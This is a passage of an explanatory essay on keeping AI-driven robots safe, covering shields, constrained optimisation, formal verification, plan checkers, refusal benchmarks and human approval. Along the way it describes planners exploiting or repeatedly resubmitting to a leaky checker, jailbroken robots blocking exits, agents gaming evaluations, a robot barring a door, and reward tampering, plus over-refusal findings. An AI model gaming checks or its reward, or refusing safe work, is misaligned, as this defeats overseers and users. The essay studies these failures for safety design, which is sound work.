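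The shield can give the robot a list of safe actions before each choice, or check the choice afterwards and correct it if necessary. If it checks afterwards, a planner that doesn't account for the shield might choose plan D, have its push on the bench cancelled, and keep retrying all shift without painting a cube. To avoid this, the planner needs to be able to replan without the blocked action.

The guarantee holds however the robot learns or plans, so designers don't have to understand how a complicated policy works. But the model has to be accurate. If it leaves out a draught that carries paint across the room, the shield will allow sprays that reach the worker.

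*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents with and without shields on a slippery grid beside lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. Agents with shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 or 0.001 had few such accidents and earned high rewards early on.

A shield with a risk threshold of zero might stop the robot from painting, but one that allows a small risk in each action may let the total risk grow. Suppose painting one cube without pausing carries a 0.2% chance of injury, and the shield blocks any action with a chance above 0.5%. The shield would let the robot paint all ten cubes without pausing, which is plan B, even though the risk for the shift comes to about 2%.

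Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit without restricting any policy that already meets it. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be sent to either of two rooms. Each room offers one harmful action, and the designers accept harm at most half the time. A robot that would take the harmful action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, while a robot that would take it in both causes harm every time. The shield observes only which room the robot is in, so it cannot tell the two robots apart.

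The shield can still keep to the limit if it is set in advance to allow the action in one room and block it in the other. Heck and colleagues build shields that extend such permissions step by step, though a permissive shield may need a large record of past behaviour. Overruling a few acceptable policies seems worthwhile when the harm is an injury.

### Limits on outcomes

A constrained Markov decision process sets the limit on the policy as a whole. It adds one or more costs to the usual states, actions and rewards. In the formulation that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, the best policy is

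$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_C}{\arg\max}\; J(\pi), \qquad \Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy π, $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is its expected total of cost *i*, and $d_i$ is the limit on that cost. The constraints rule out any policy that exceeds a limit, however much reward it earns. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still gives this as the standard objective. Each limit applies to an average, so meeting it does not guarantee that any particular shift will be accident-free.

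In the workshop, let the cost be injuries and the limit 1% per shift. Of the four plans, only A qualifies. But a robot that tosses a coin at the start of the shift and follows plan A or plan B accordingly has exactly a 1% chance of injuring the worker, and it paints 9.4 cubes on average. That is the best it can do with these plans. As *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes, there may be no best policy that always acts the same way, so the search has to include random ones. (The gentler version of plan D injures nobody and paints ten cubes, so it would beat the coin toss unless the designers also set a limit on confinement.)

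A penalty cannot make the coin toss the robot's single best option. Under the earlier penalty of *w* times the chance of injury, plans A and B and every mixture of them score equally at *w* = 40. At any other value of *w*, one of the two plans scores highest.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the sensible policy is random. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle, between them. From the middle it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. If it chooses at random each time, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place. No fixed set of rewards reliably produces this behaviour. If either region has a higher reward than the middle, the robot settles permanently in the region with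 the highest reward. If both regions have lower rewards than the middle, it returns to the middle at every opportunity and spends only half its time in the two regions combined, instead of the required two thirds. If all three rewards are equal, every pattern of movement gives the same total reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by adjusting the rewards while the robot runs, so that a neglected region gets a higher reward.

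The more practical difference is that a constraint limits the risk itself, whereas a penalty only sets how much the risk lowers a plan's score. Suppose *w* = 50 is enough to make the robot pick plan A on an ordinary day. On a busy day the worker keeps walking past, and plan A paints only seven cubes. Plan B still scores 9.8 − 1 = 8.8 if its risk hasn't changed, so the robot switches to plan B and stops pausing. A 1% limit on the risk of injury would still rule plan B out.

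Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument about deep learning in general. They describe a network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method could meet this requirement in one. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning, while raising a limit from 1% to 2% is a visible decision that people can contest.

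Constraints have weaknesses too. A maximiser will go right up to the limit if doing so increases its utility at all, as the coin toss shows. Setting the limit to zero may leave no useful policy. Ramirez and colleagues accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a model may satisfy a constraint in training but break it on new data.

Staying within the limit is harder during training, because the robot is still learning. Achiam and colleagues, whose motivating example is a factory arm learning to assemble a product near people, bound how far each update can push the cost past its limit. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cap of 0.01 on how far each update can change the policy, it permits an excess of about 1,400 times the largest average change in expected cost that the new policy's choices make in any one state.

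### The chess program and the coffee machine

Chess programs are good evidence that restricting a machine's actions limits the harm it can do. A chess program plays far better than any human and searches as hard as its hardware allows, yet it never insults its opponent or tampers with the clock, because it searches only legal moves. Even if it were wrongly rewarded for losing pawns, it would play terrible chess but still make only legal moves. By contrast, the language models in Palisade Research's chess test could also act outside the game.

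Strength alone does not make a maximiser dangerous. But chess has two advantages over the workshop. Its rules specify every legal move and the exact result, and no sequence of legal moves can injure anyone, whereas the workshop robot can injure someone by spraying a cube.

*Fetch The Coffee!* applies the distinction to Russell's coffee robot by separating two machines that can be confused in the argument. The first is a cup holder on wheels that comes when called. Its designers decided in advance which coffee it would bring and how. It might scald someone's ankle, but it has no means of, say, freezing the coffee to prevent spills. The second is a general servant that can fetch coffee, take a message to a colleague or look for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, without specific training for any of these tasks.

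The essay suggests that the servant might be safer than Russell's argument implies. To fetch coffee, it has to work out whose coffee the person means, how much to bring and not to detour through Timbuktu. It would be odd if a servant that understood all this concluded that killing someone on the way was fine. This is a reasonable point about competence, but understanding what people want would not by itself make the servant act on it.

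A commenter better explains why the cup holder is safe. People can consider everything it might do before they switch it on, and they can put it somewhere they have checked, where its movements won't trigger anything dangerous. Neither condition holds for the servant. People want general machines for problems whose solutions they cannot list themselves, and they would have little need for one if they could list and check every useful action.

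If a robot is permitted only 20 actions, designers can inspect each one, but harm may come from a combination, such as picking up a bench and putting it down against a door. The robot can carry out about ten trillion different sequences of ten steps, which is too many to inspect one at a time.

The reply is about general-purpose robots, and many jobs don't need one. A workshop owner who only wants red cubes can buy a single-purpose machine like the cup holder. The difficulty comes when the owner wants one robot to paint, tidy the storeroom and deal with whatever else comes up.

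### Permitted changes to objects

If designers can't list every acceptable action, they might list the acceptable effects. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposes whitelisting, which penalises every change to an object unless the change is on a list. The list can come from examples of acceptable behaviour, such as videos of people at work. In the workshop, whitelisting would allow a white cube to become a red cube, but not the reverse.

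The robot divides the scene into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class. Suppose it is 95% sure that a jacket is white, and after spraying it is 95% sure that the jacket is red. It then receives a penalty proportional to the probability that has shifted from white to red, which is 0.9. In tests on 100 randomly generated grids, an agent with a whitelist completed every grid without side effects when sensor noise was reasonable. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

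Gaps in a list of permitted changes are less dangerous than gaps in a list of forbidden ones. If the designers forget to permit painting blue cubes, the robot leaves some useful work undone, whereas if they forget to forbid painting red jackets, it could paint a person who is wearing one.

The whitelist still depends on how the robot classifies things. Under the gentler version of plan D, the bench and the door keep their classes, so the robot incurs no penalty unless "barred door" is a separate class. Whitelisting is also a penalty, so the designers still have to choose its weight.

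TurnTrout lists further problems. A robot that doesn't track things out of view could set off some damage, look away and then treat the broken object as a new one. Because the method allows for sensor noise, slow enough damage might pass as noise. The robot would incur no penalty for running a strong magnet over a hard drive, since the drive would still count as a drive. If the robot came to represent the floor as separate tiles, removing a tile might no longer count as breaking the floor.

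The robot may also be "clingy" and stop other people from changing things, as the agents in the sushi restaurant did. It might lock objects in protective storage before doing its task. TurnTrout was fairly confident that whitelisting could help in the short and medium term but sceptical that it would work in much more capable systems. One commenter feared that methods good enough for housecleaning robots would give people a false sense of security about such systems.

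### Speed, distance and force near people

Industrial safety engineers focus on the robot's movements rather than its goals. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, incorporates guidance on shared workspaces that was previously a separate document. The standard covers the robot and the complete installation, including the tool the robot carries.

One method in the standard, speed and separation monitoring, slows or stops the robot so that no part of it can reach a person while still moving. Suppose a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. The worker covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and, if it slows evenly, another 0.2 metres while braking. The robot must therefore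 begin to stop when they are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error. A sprayer needs more room because paint travels further than the arm.

Another method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps the force and pressure low enough to avoid injury, with different limits for different parts of the body. This suits a slow arm with rounded edges, but limiting the arm's force would not protect someone from a jet of paint in the face.

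Neither method depends on the robot's objective. The distance is the same whether the robot is maximising R1, R2 or nothing. This is a great strength, because the robot still has to stop even if designers get the reward wrong. The methods do depend on the sensors detecting people, the brakes working and the robot being unable to interfere with either. They also address only some of the ways a machine can harm someone. For example, a robot that has trapped a worker by barring the door satisfies both methods if it is standing still three metres away.

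### Robots directed by language models

Robots that take instructions through a language model often have no explicit objective that designers could narrow, so engineers have limited which of the model's commands reach the motors. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) connected four language models to the same wheeled robot through a program that permits only listed functions and caps the speed at 1 metre per second. The program also blocks changes to the robot's settings, which might otherwise bypass the cap. When it refuses a command, it returns the reason so that the model can plan again.

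Under identical limits, some models proposed forbidden actions up to 4.8 times as often as others. Some test instructions, such as "Maximum speed, no limits", invited these proposals. The program records every refusal, which gives designers evidence of what the robot would have done without the limits. In the workshop, a record of repeated attempts to move the bench would reveal the fault in R2 before anyone was locked in. Cardenas and colleagues do not claim that their limits certify the robot as safe, and they leave collision avoidance to other layers.

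Other systems use several layers of protection. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) checks each command against limits on joints, workspace, speed and acceleration, while real robots keep their own torque limits and hardware emergency stops, so a software error does not remove the last layer. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot whose safety filter measures the clearance in four directions before each move, shortens moves that would go too far and blocks navigation if no direction is clear. The filter runs outside the language model, so the model's output cannot switch it off. The paper lists force limits and safety around people among the open problems.

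A harder task is to recognise when a normally permitted action is dangerous. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates written laboratory rules into checks that run before each action. For example, the robot may pour liquids, but a check stops it from pouring hydrochloric acid into sodium hypochlorite. In simulated laboratory tasks, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% when a model with no special training translated the rules, and 23.8% with the full system. Translation errors are a likely cause of the remaining unsafe events, since the full system reproduced the exact condition that human annotators had written in only 23.1% of cases.

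*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) addresses deliberate misuse. It cites earlier work in which malicious prompts led robots, including commercial ones, to collide with people or block emergency exits. The proposed system gives general rules, such as "do not harm humans", to a second language model that never receives the user's instructions. This model turns the rules into precise restrictions for the robot's current surroundings, and a separate program replaces any plan that breaks them. Under such attacks, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92.3% to under 2.5%. The program provably enforces the restrictions it receives, but the robot can still block an exit if the second model omits the restriction against doing so.

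## Checking plans before they are carried out

A filter that checks one action at a time might allow every step of the gentler plan D. A checker that examines the whole plan can detect that the steps together would leave the worker locked in. To do so, it needs the plan in a form it can read, a model that predicts the plan's effects, and a definition of harm. It also has to finish before the robot takes its first action. This safeguard is better suited to planners such as the workshop robot than to a trained policy that turns camera frames straight into motor commands, because such a policy produces no plan for the checker to read.

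### Constraints inside the planner

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) designed a way for planning programs to check their plans before carrying them out. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. The paper opens with two examples of specification failures. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software robot, told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

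Their first constraint, dont-disturb(C), forbids the robot to make a statement C false at any point in the plan. Let $W_0$ be the state of the world at the start and $W_j$ the state after the *j*-th action. A plan of *n* actions satisfies the constraint if, for every way θ of filling in the names in C,

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta \quad \text{for all } j = 1, \dots, n,$$

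where ⊨ means that the statement on the right is true in the state on the left. The constraint protects only what was true at the start. If C says that every file is private and one file is already public, the robot may leave that file alone but must not expose any others. As a result, no two of these constraints can conflict, since a robot that does nothing satisfies all of them.

The second constraint, restore(C), applies only when the plan has finished. It covers tidying up, such as closing drawers, and the robot can ignore it if the user's goal requires a mess, whereas a dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's orders. If the designers of the workshop robot wrote restore(the door is clear), the robot could block the door with the bench for the whole shift, as long as it moved the bench back afterwards. To rule out plan D, they need dont-disturb(the door is clear).

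The planner builds a plan one action at a time. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with every constraint. If it finds a conflict, it can respond in four ways.

| Response | When it is available | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Someone has already blocked the door, so another bench changes nothing |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition | Spraying paints the worker only if the worker is in range, so the planner adds the goal of having the worker out of range |
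| Evade | The constraint allows an alternative | Everything off the tray must be unpainted or covered, so the robot puts a sheet over the bench first |
| Refuse | Always | The planner drops the action and looks for another |

Suppose the designers write dont-disturb constraints to keep the door clear and the worker unpainted. Pushing the bench against the door always blocks it, and the constraint allows no alternative, so the planner has to refuse that action, which rules out both versions of plan D. Spraying a cube calls for confrontation, meaning that the planner may add the action only if it also ensures that the worker is out of range. This turns plan B into plan A. Evasion is riskier because, if the rule about covers applies to everything off the tray, the robot could satisfy it by throwing a sheet over the worker.

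Testing an action against a constraint takes little computation. The number of comparisons grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint, so testing an action with five effects against a constraint made of four simple statements takes about 20 comparisons. However, constraints can rule out the easy plans, and the planner may then search for much longer or never stop.

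Weld and Etzioni considered two more ambitious methods and rejected both because they required too much computation. In the first, the agent would use a general logic of time to prove that each action was harmless before taking it, which they called elegant but intractable. In the second, the agent would have a utility function that included harm. The planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any plan that met its goal and constraints, which in the worst case would mean examining every plan.

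The method cannot handle risk. It assumes that the robot knows the starting state completely, that its actions have predictable results, and that nothing else changes the world. A worker who walks about breaks the last assumption. The method also cannot represent Plan B's 2% chance of injury, because it treats spraying a cube as either certain to paint the worker or certain not to. The designers could be cautious and describe every possible injury as certain, but the planner might then rule out spraying altogether.

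Weld and Etzioni also considered a vigilant robot, which would stop people from harming themselves. They expected users to find it "extremely annoying". With incomplete information, it might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

### Proving that no outcome is harmful

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tries. One useful technique for moving robots is reachability analysis, which calculates every state the robot and its surroundings could reach and checks whether any is unsafe.

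Suppose the robot plans to spray for two seconds, and the paint stays in the air for another second. A worker who walks at no more than 1.6 metres per second can cover 4.8 metres in those three seconds. If the worker starts 5 metres from the spray, the circle of places the worker could reach doesn't touch the paint, and the step passes. If the worker starts 4 metres away, the circle overlaps the paint and the step fails, even if the worker is sitting still.

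The checker needs only a limit that the worker won't exceed, not a prediction of where the worker will go. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it covers everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. A checker that uses one may reject safe plans, but it won't approve an unsafe plan unless the limit is wrong, as it would be here if the worker ran.

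The designers can combine the safety requirement with the task by posing a reach-avoid problem, which asks for a plan that reaches ten red cubes and avoids every unsafe state. They don't need to write down everything they want, but they do have to specify the unsafe states, and a barred door will count as unsafe only if somebody includes it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checks of this kind for very capable AI systems. In this design, a world model predicts what the system's outputs would do, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit. As with a shield, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI produced the plan.

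Each part can be more or less rigorous. Verifiers range from level 0, with no numerical guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three levels count as strong. Specifications range from none to an account of everything people might want in every context, at level 7. At level 1, the specification is the intuitions of a pool of human judges. A person can be modelled as a set of possible behaviours, and the plan must then be safe for all of them, as with the worker's circle.

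One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose specification includes cleaning rooms, fetching things and "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Somebody would have to turn that last phrase into mathematics, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with disputed edge cases. They also warn that Goodhart's law applies to measurable stand-ins for harm.

They answer the objection that no model of the world is perfect with a simple bound. If a plan has *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

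$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For a workshop robot that acts once a second through an eight-hour shift, *n* is 28,800. Even if ε is one in a million, the bound is only about 97%. The remaining 2.8% is more than plan B's chance of injury, so a proof about a long plan is of little use unless the model is extremely reliable. Shorter plans help, so the robot could verify one tray at a time and stop safely if it has no verified plan for the next.

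Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that engineers use models to estimate bridge failure, and nobody treats the estimates as guarantees. The history is good evidence for careful modelling, but it gives less support to the idea of proof.

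Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The proof covered faults in the program but not a short circuit or the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof would not reduce the other 80%. Similarly, verifying the workshop robot's planner would not prevent a jammed nozzle from spraying the worker.

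*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Dickson had argued that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years. The reply proposes asking only whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus is safe in this respect, though the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The reply accepts that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots or problems that depend on what one individual does. The workshop involves both kinds of problem, since the worker's walking speed has a reliable limit, but whether the worker minds a closed door is harder to express as a number.

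In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even small AI models are far too large for verification tools. Size is less of a problem when the verifier checks a plan for ten cubes rather than the network that wrote it. His other objection is harder to avoid. He says the proposal has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort listing what could go wrong and why.

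ARIA, a British public research agency, has funded this approach since 2024. It originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying gatekeeper. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped a planned stage of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's programme now concentrates on verification tools, starting with cybersecurity.

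Ammann expects AI to take over much of the search for proofs, since a small trusted program can check a proof far more easily than anyone can find one. This partly answers Weld and Etzioni's worry about computing time. People would still need to audit the specification and assumptions. In the workshop, they could skip reading the proof that plan A is safe, but they would have to read the definition of harm and ask whether the worker ever runs.

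### A wrong model and a leaky checker

Suppose the checker rejects any plan with a predicted chance of injury above 0.1%. Its model assumes that the worker stays behind a line on the floor, so it estimates plan B's risk at 0.05%, when the true risk is 2%. The checker rejects plans C and D but passes plans A and B. Under R2, the robot then picks plan B, because 9.8 is higher than 9. Although every step of the check was correct, the robot will injure someone about 40 times in 2,000 shifts, while the model predicted one injury.

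The designers could find the error from experience, but perhaps only after somebody is hurt. If the model were right, the chance of an injury in the first 50 shifts would be 2.5%, but it is actually 64%. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup system if they diverge. In the workshop, such a monitor could detect the worker crossing the line on the first day.

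The designers could also have the model estimate an upper limit on the risk instead of a best guess. If that limit were 3% for plan B, the plan would fail the check. Plan A might fail too, if there were too little evidence about pausing to show that the risk was below 0.1%. The robot would then do nothing until the designers learned more.

The second error concerns the checker's reliability. Suppose the robot can choose among 1,000 harmless plans, which all pass, and 1,000 harmful ones, each of which has a 1% chance of wrongly passing. About ten harmful plans will get through. A robot that picks at random from the plans that passed will choose a harmful one about 1% of the time. A maximiser picks the plan with the highest score, so if the harmful plans outscore the harmless ones, as D outscores A, it will almost certainly choose a harmful one. The chance that the checker stops all 1,000 is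 0.004%.

The same checker is therefore 99% safe with one robot and nearly useless with the other. To keep the chance of any harmful plan getting through below 1%, the checker would have to wrongly pass no more than one harmful plan in 100,000. A robot with more plans to choose from would need an even better checker.

### Searching for the checker's mistakes

This calculation treats the checker's mistakes as random. The mistakes do more harm if the robot searches for the plan that the checker rates highest. A plan can get a high rating because it is good or because the checker has overrated it, and a wider search finds more plans of both kinds. The chosen plan therefore tends to be worse than its rating suggests, an effect decision theorists call the optimiser's curse.

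Suppose a set of plans are all equally good, and the checker's ratings are off by about one point either way, following a bell curve. On average, the best-rated of five plans is overrated by 1.2 points, the best of 1,000 by 3.2 and the best of a million by 4.9. Errors of that size may be tolerable, but rare plans that the checker gets wildly wrong are more dangerous. If one plan in a million is mistakenly given a thousand points, a robot that compares five plans will almost never consider such a plan, while a robot that compares ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it.

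A plan can be faulty even if the robot never tampers with its reward. As with the AI that acts on whatever people would approve, the highest-rated plan may be one that misleads the reviewer, and fixing one flaw leaves others to exploit. On this argument, designers should avoid any system in which one part searches for highly rated plans and another has to detect the misleading ones, even for a goal as simple as painting cubes.

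One reply is that judging a plan is easier than devising one, so a checker could catch bad plans from a planner of similar ability. This is plausible when the planner isn't trying to mislead the checker, but much less plausible when the planner knows how the checker works and gains by exploiting it.

Another approach is to search less hard. Weld and Etzioni's planner stops at the first plan that meets its goal and constraints. They chose this for speed, but it also gives the planner less opportunity to find plans that exploit errors in the specification. A quantiliser limits the search differently. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, so searching further gains nothing. For the workshop, such a specification might ask for at least eight red cubes and an injury risk below 0.1%. The protection disappears if the robot still uses R2 to choose among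 the plans that pass.

Designers also have to consider what happens after the checker rejects a plan. If the robot can revise and resubmit without limit, it can search by trial and error for a plan that passes. If the checker wrongly passes 1% of harmful plans, a robot that submits 100 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

In a reply to critics, the co-author suggests removing the AI's choice of plan. If the verifier accepts a plan only with a proof that it is the sole correct solution, the AI can either submit that plan or decline. This was meant to stop an AI from hiding dangerous effects in an approved answer, but it would also stop a maximiser from choosing among faulty plans that the verifier wrongly accepts. However, few practical tasks have a single solution. To create one, the workshop's designers would have to specify the order of the cubes and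 the length of every pause, which would mean writing most of the plan themselves.

The most direct reply is to give the robot an objective that already penalises injuries, so that it gains nothing from having a dangerous plan approved. The checker would then catch occasional mistakes instead of working against the planner. The objective is still hard to write, but a partly successful objective and an imperfect checker can make up for some of each other's failures. With the patched reward from earlier, the robot would choose plan A even if the checker approved all four plans.

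### Do robot planners turn down dangerous tasks?

Robots that plan with language models could act as their own checkers by refusing dangerous tasks. Researchers have tested this mostly in simulated homes. SafeAgentBench, a benchmark that Yin and colleagues published in 2024, contains 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, covering ten types of physical hazard. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), planners rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of eight planners rejected 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks.

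*SafeMind* (2025) ran planners built on OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same benchmark. The existing designs tended to accept hazardous instructions and differed mainly in how often they carried them out successfully. Some harm was therefore avoided only because the planners failed, and better planners would lose that protection. An agent with built-in safety checks rejected far more of the unsafe tasks and safely completed the highest share of the long tasks.

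Refusal is useful only if the robot still does its ordinary work, so *MADRA* (2025) measures both.

| Planner | Unsafe instructions rejected | Safe instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard designs | Almost none | About 48–68% |
| Prompted to reason about safety | 85% | Not given here; it also refused safe tasks |
| Several models debate the risk | 92% | 73% |

The debate method did better than the standard designs on both measures. It still let through 8% of the unsafe instructions, eight times the error rate of the leaky checker above, even though nobody was searching for instructions it would miss.

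*AGENTSAFE* (2025) scores perception, planning and action separately to find out where the failures arise. Its agents identified the objects correctly in 95–100% of cases with hazardous instructions, so poor vision was not the main problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* concludes that agents fail to turn their recognition of hazards into safe plans, but the perception score shows only that they recognised the objects. A robot can identify a bench and a door without working out that the bench could block the door and trap somebody behind it.

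Most of these tests also rely on dangerous instructions, whereas the workshop needs to catch harmful plans that follow from harmless requests such as "paint the ten cubes". IS-Bench, which Lu and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer. It has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks, and it checks whether the agent takes each precaution at the right point. A workshop version might check that the robot waits for the worker to move away before it opens the nozzle. In IS-Bench, prompting the agents to think about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

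Many of these tests used older, less capable models, so current planners may refuse dangerous tasks more often than the results suggest. The tests still show that a planner that can carry out household tasks doesn't necessarily check them for danger.

### Approval by people

A person can also review the plan. IO+'s *Does AI really do what you ask?* (2026) describes a method developed by Panagiotis Kalogeropoulos, a master's student at Fontys University of Applied Sciences, and the researcher Herman Jurjus. An AI turns an instruction into code, and the system assesses the code's risks from the viewpoints of different stakeholders. People can then approve or reject the code. A panel of AI systems also scores possible failures, such as a robot colliding with something. If the risk found by either check exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the action and requests human control. The article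 does not report how many dangerous actions the method stops or how long it takes.

Human reviewers help most with harms that the definition of harm omits, such as confinement. They help less with plan B, which looks like plan A without the pauses. A reviewer can't see a 2% risk in a list of spraying commands and would need the model's prediction, including any errors in it. A human reviewer and an automatic checker can therefore each catch some problems that the other misses, provided that the reviewer sees the plan itself and not just the checker's result.

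Approval also takes time. If a review takes two minutes and the robot submits a plan for each of 30 trays a day, someone spends an hour a day reviewing plans while the robot waits. Sending only the most doubtful tenth to a person cuts this to six minutes, but the person then never sees a dangerous plan that the checker wrongly classifies as safe. If a person reviews every plan, they may stop reading closely after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

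Suppose ten harmful plans have passed the leaky checker and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all ten is 35%, so a robot that keeps submitting its next-best plan will probably get one approved. A sensible reviewer would switch the robot off after catching the first plan to bar the door and have the designers fix R2.

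## Stopping learning after deployment

A robot that keeps learning after deployment may come to behave differently than it did in testing, so its test results may no longer apply. Designers can prevent this by stopping learning at deployment. But "learning" covers several processes, and switching off one leaves the others running.

### What the designers might switch off

An exploratory action is one the robot takes to find out what will happen, such as trying a new spray angle. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and a robot can keep adjusting them from ordinary shifts without deliberate experiments. A robot with fixed parameters can still adapt by using its stored memory or what it observed earlier in the shift, much as a language model follows an instruction from several messages ago. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, count both parameter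 changes and adaptation from context as learning.

| What the designers switch off | What the robot no longer does | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory actions | Spray at a new angle to see what happens | Adjust its parameters after ordinary shifts |
| Changes to parameters | Turn a lucky accident into a habit | Remember that the bench fits against the door |
| Adaptation from memory or context | Use anything it observed before this moment | Plan from the current camera frame |

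Few designers would want to remove memory completely. A robot that remembered nothing from the past minute would not know that a worker had just walked behind a cabinet. Clearing the memory between shifts is more practical, though the robot could still adapt within a shift.

An agent can find harmful ways to complete a task even when its parameters are fixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked out how to pass their tasks within hours during an evaluation, which normally doesn't change a model's parameters.

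### Plan D without any learning

The workshop planner can choose plan D on its first morning with all three kinds of learning switched off, because its model of the workshop already predicts that plan D will score highest under either R1 or R2. The robot expects barring the door to work, so it isn't doing it as an experiment. The planner's parameters don't change while it compares the plans, and the bench and the door are both in the camera frame.

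A trained policy with no separate planner might be able to do the same. *General agents need world models* (2025) cites evidence that such agents can learn a model of their surroundings, and even a form of planning, without being designed to. It also proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model if it performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals. The proof assumes that the agent can fully observe its surroundings, and a policy that only paints cubes might not meet the condition about varied goals. But a general-purpose household robot might, and it would keep any model it had learned after its parameters were fixed.

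### What stopping prevents

Reinforcement learning usually needs some exploration, because an agent can't learn the results of actions it never takes. If the robot chooses an action every second during an eight-hour shift and picks 1% of them at random, it takes 288 random actions per shift. If one random action in 1,000 would injure the worker, the chance of an injury is 25% per shift, even if all the robot's other actions are safe.

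Safe exploration is the problem of learning from new actions without causing serious harm. A shield can block the random actions it identifies as dangerous. A person can also choose some of the actions, so that the robot learns from those instead of its own guesses. The simplest solution is to do all the exploring before deployment, with no people nearby.

Stopping the learning also keeps the test results relevant. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 test shifts without an injury. If its true risk were 0.1% or more per shift, it would have had at most a 5% chance of doing this, so the designers have fairly good evidence that the risk is lower. That evidence applies only to the policy they tested, in conditions like those of the test. If the robot adjusts its parameters every night, it will soon be running a policy that they haven't tested.

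A robot that keeps learning after deployment can also pick up bad habits from its reward. Suppose a robot rewarded by the paint meter accidentally knocks the drain valve open, and the reading jumps. If the robot is still learning, it becomes more likely to open the valve again. Byrnes compares this to an addictive drug, which changes what a person wants only once they have tried it. Fixing the robot's parameters prevents this change, but it doesn't help with a planner whose objective is already to maximise the meter reading, because the planner can predict that opening the valve will raise the reading.

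### An agent that investigates its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue more generally, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns from reward may come to tamper with its reward through ordinary reasoning about evidence.

The argument begins with a magic box whose display always shows accurately how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Nobody has to write the objective, so if the agent still goes wrong, a badly written objective is not the reason.

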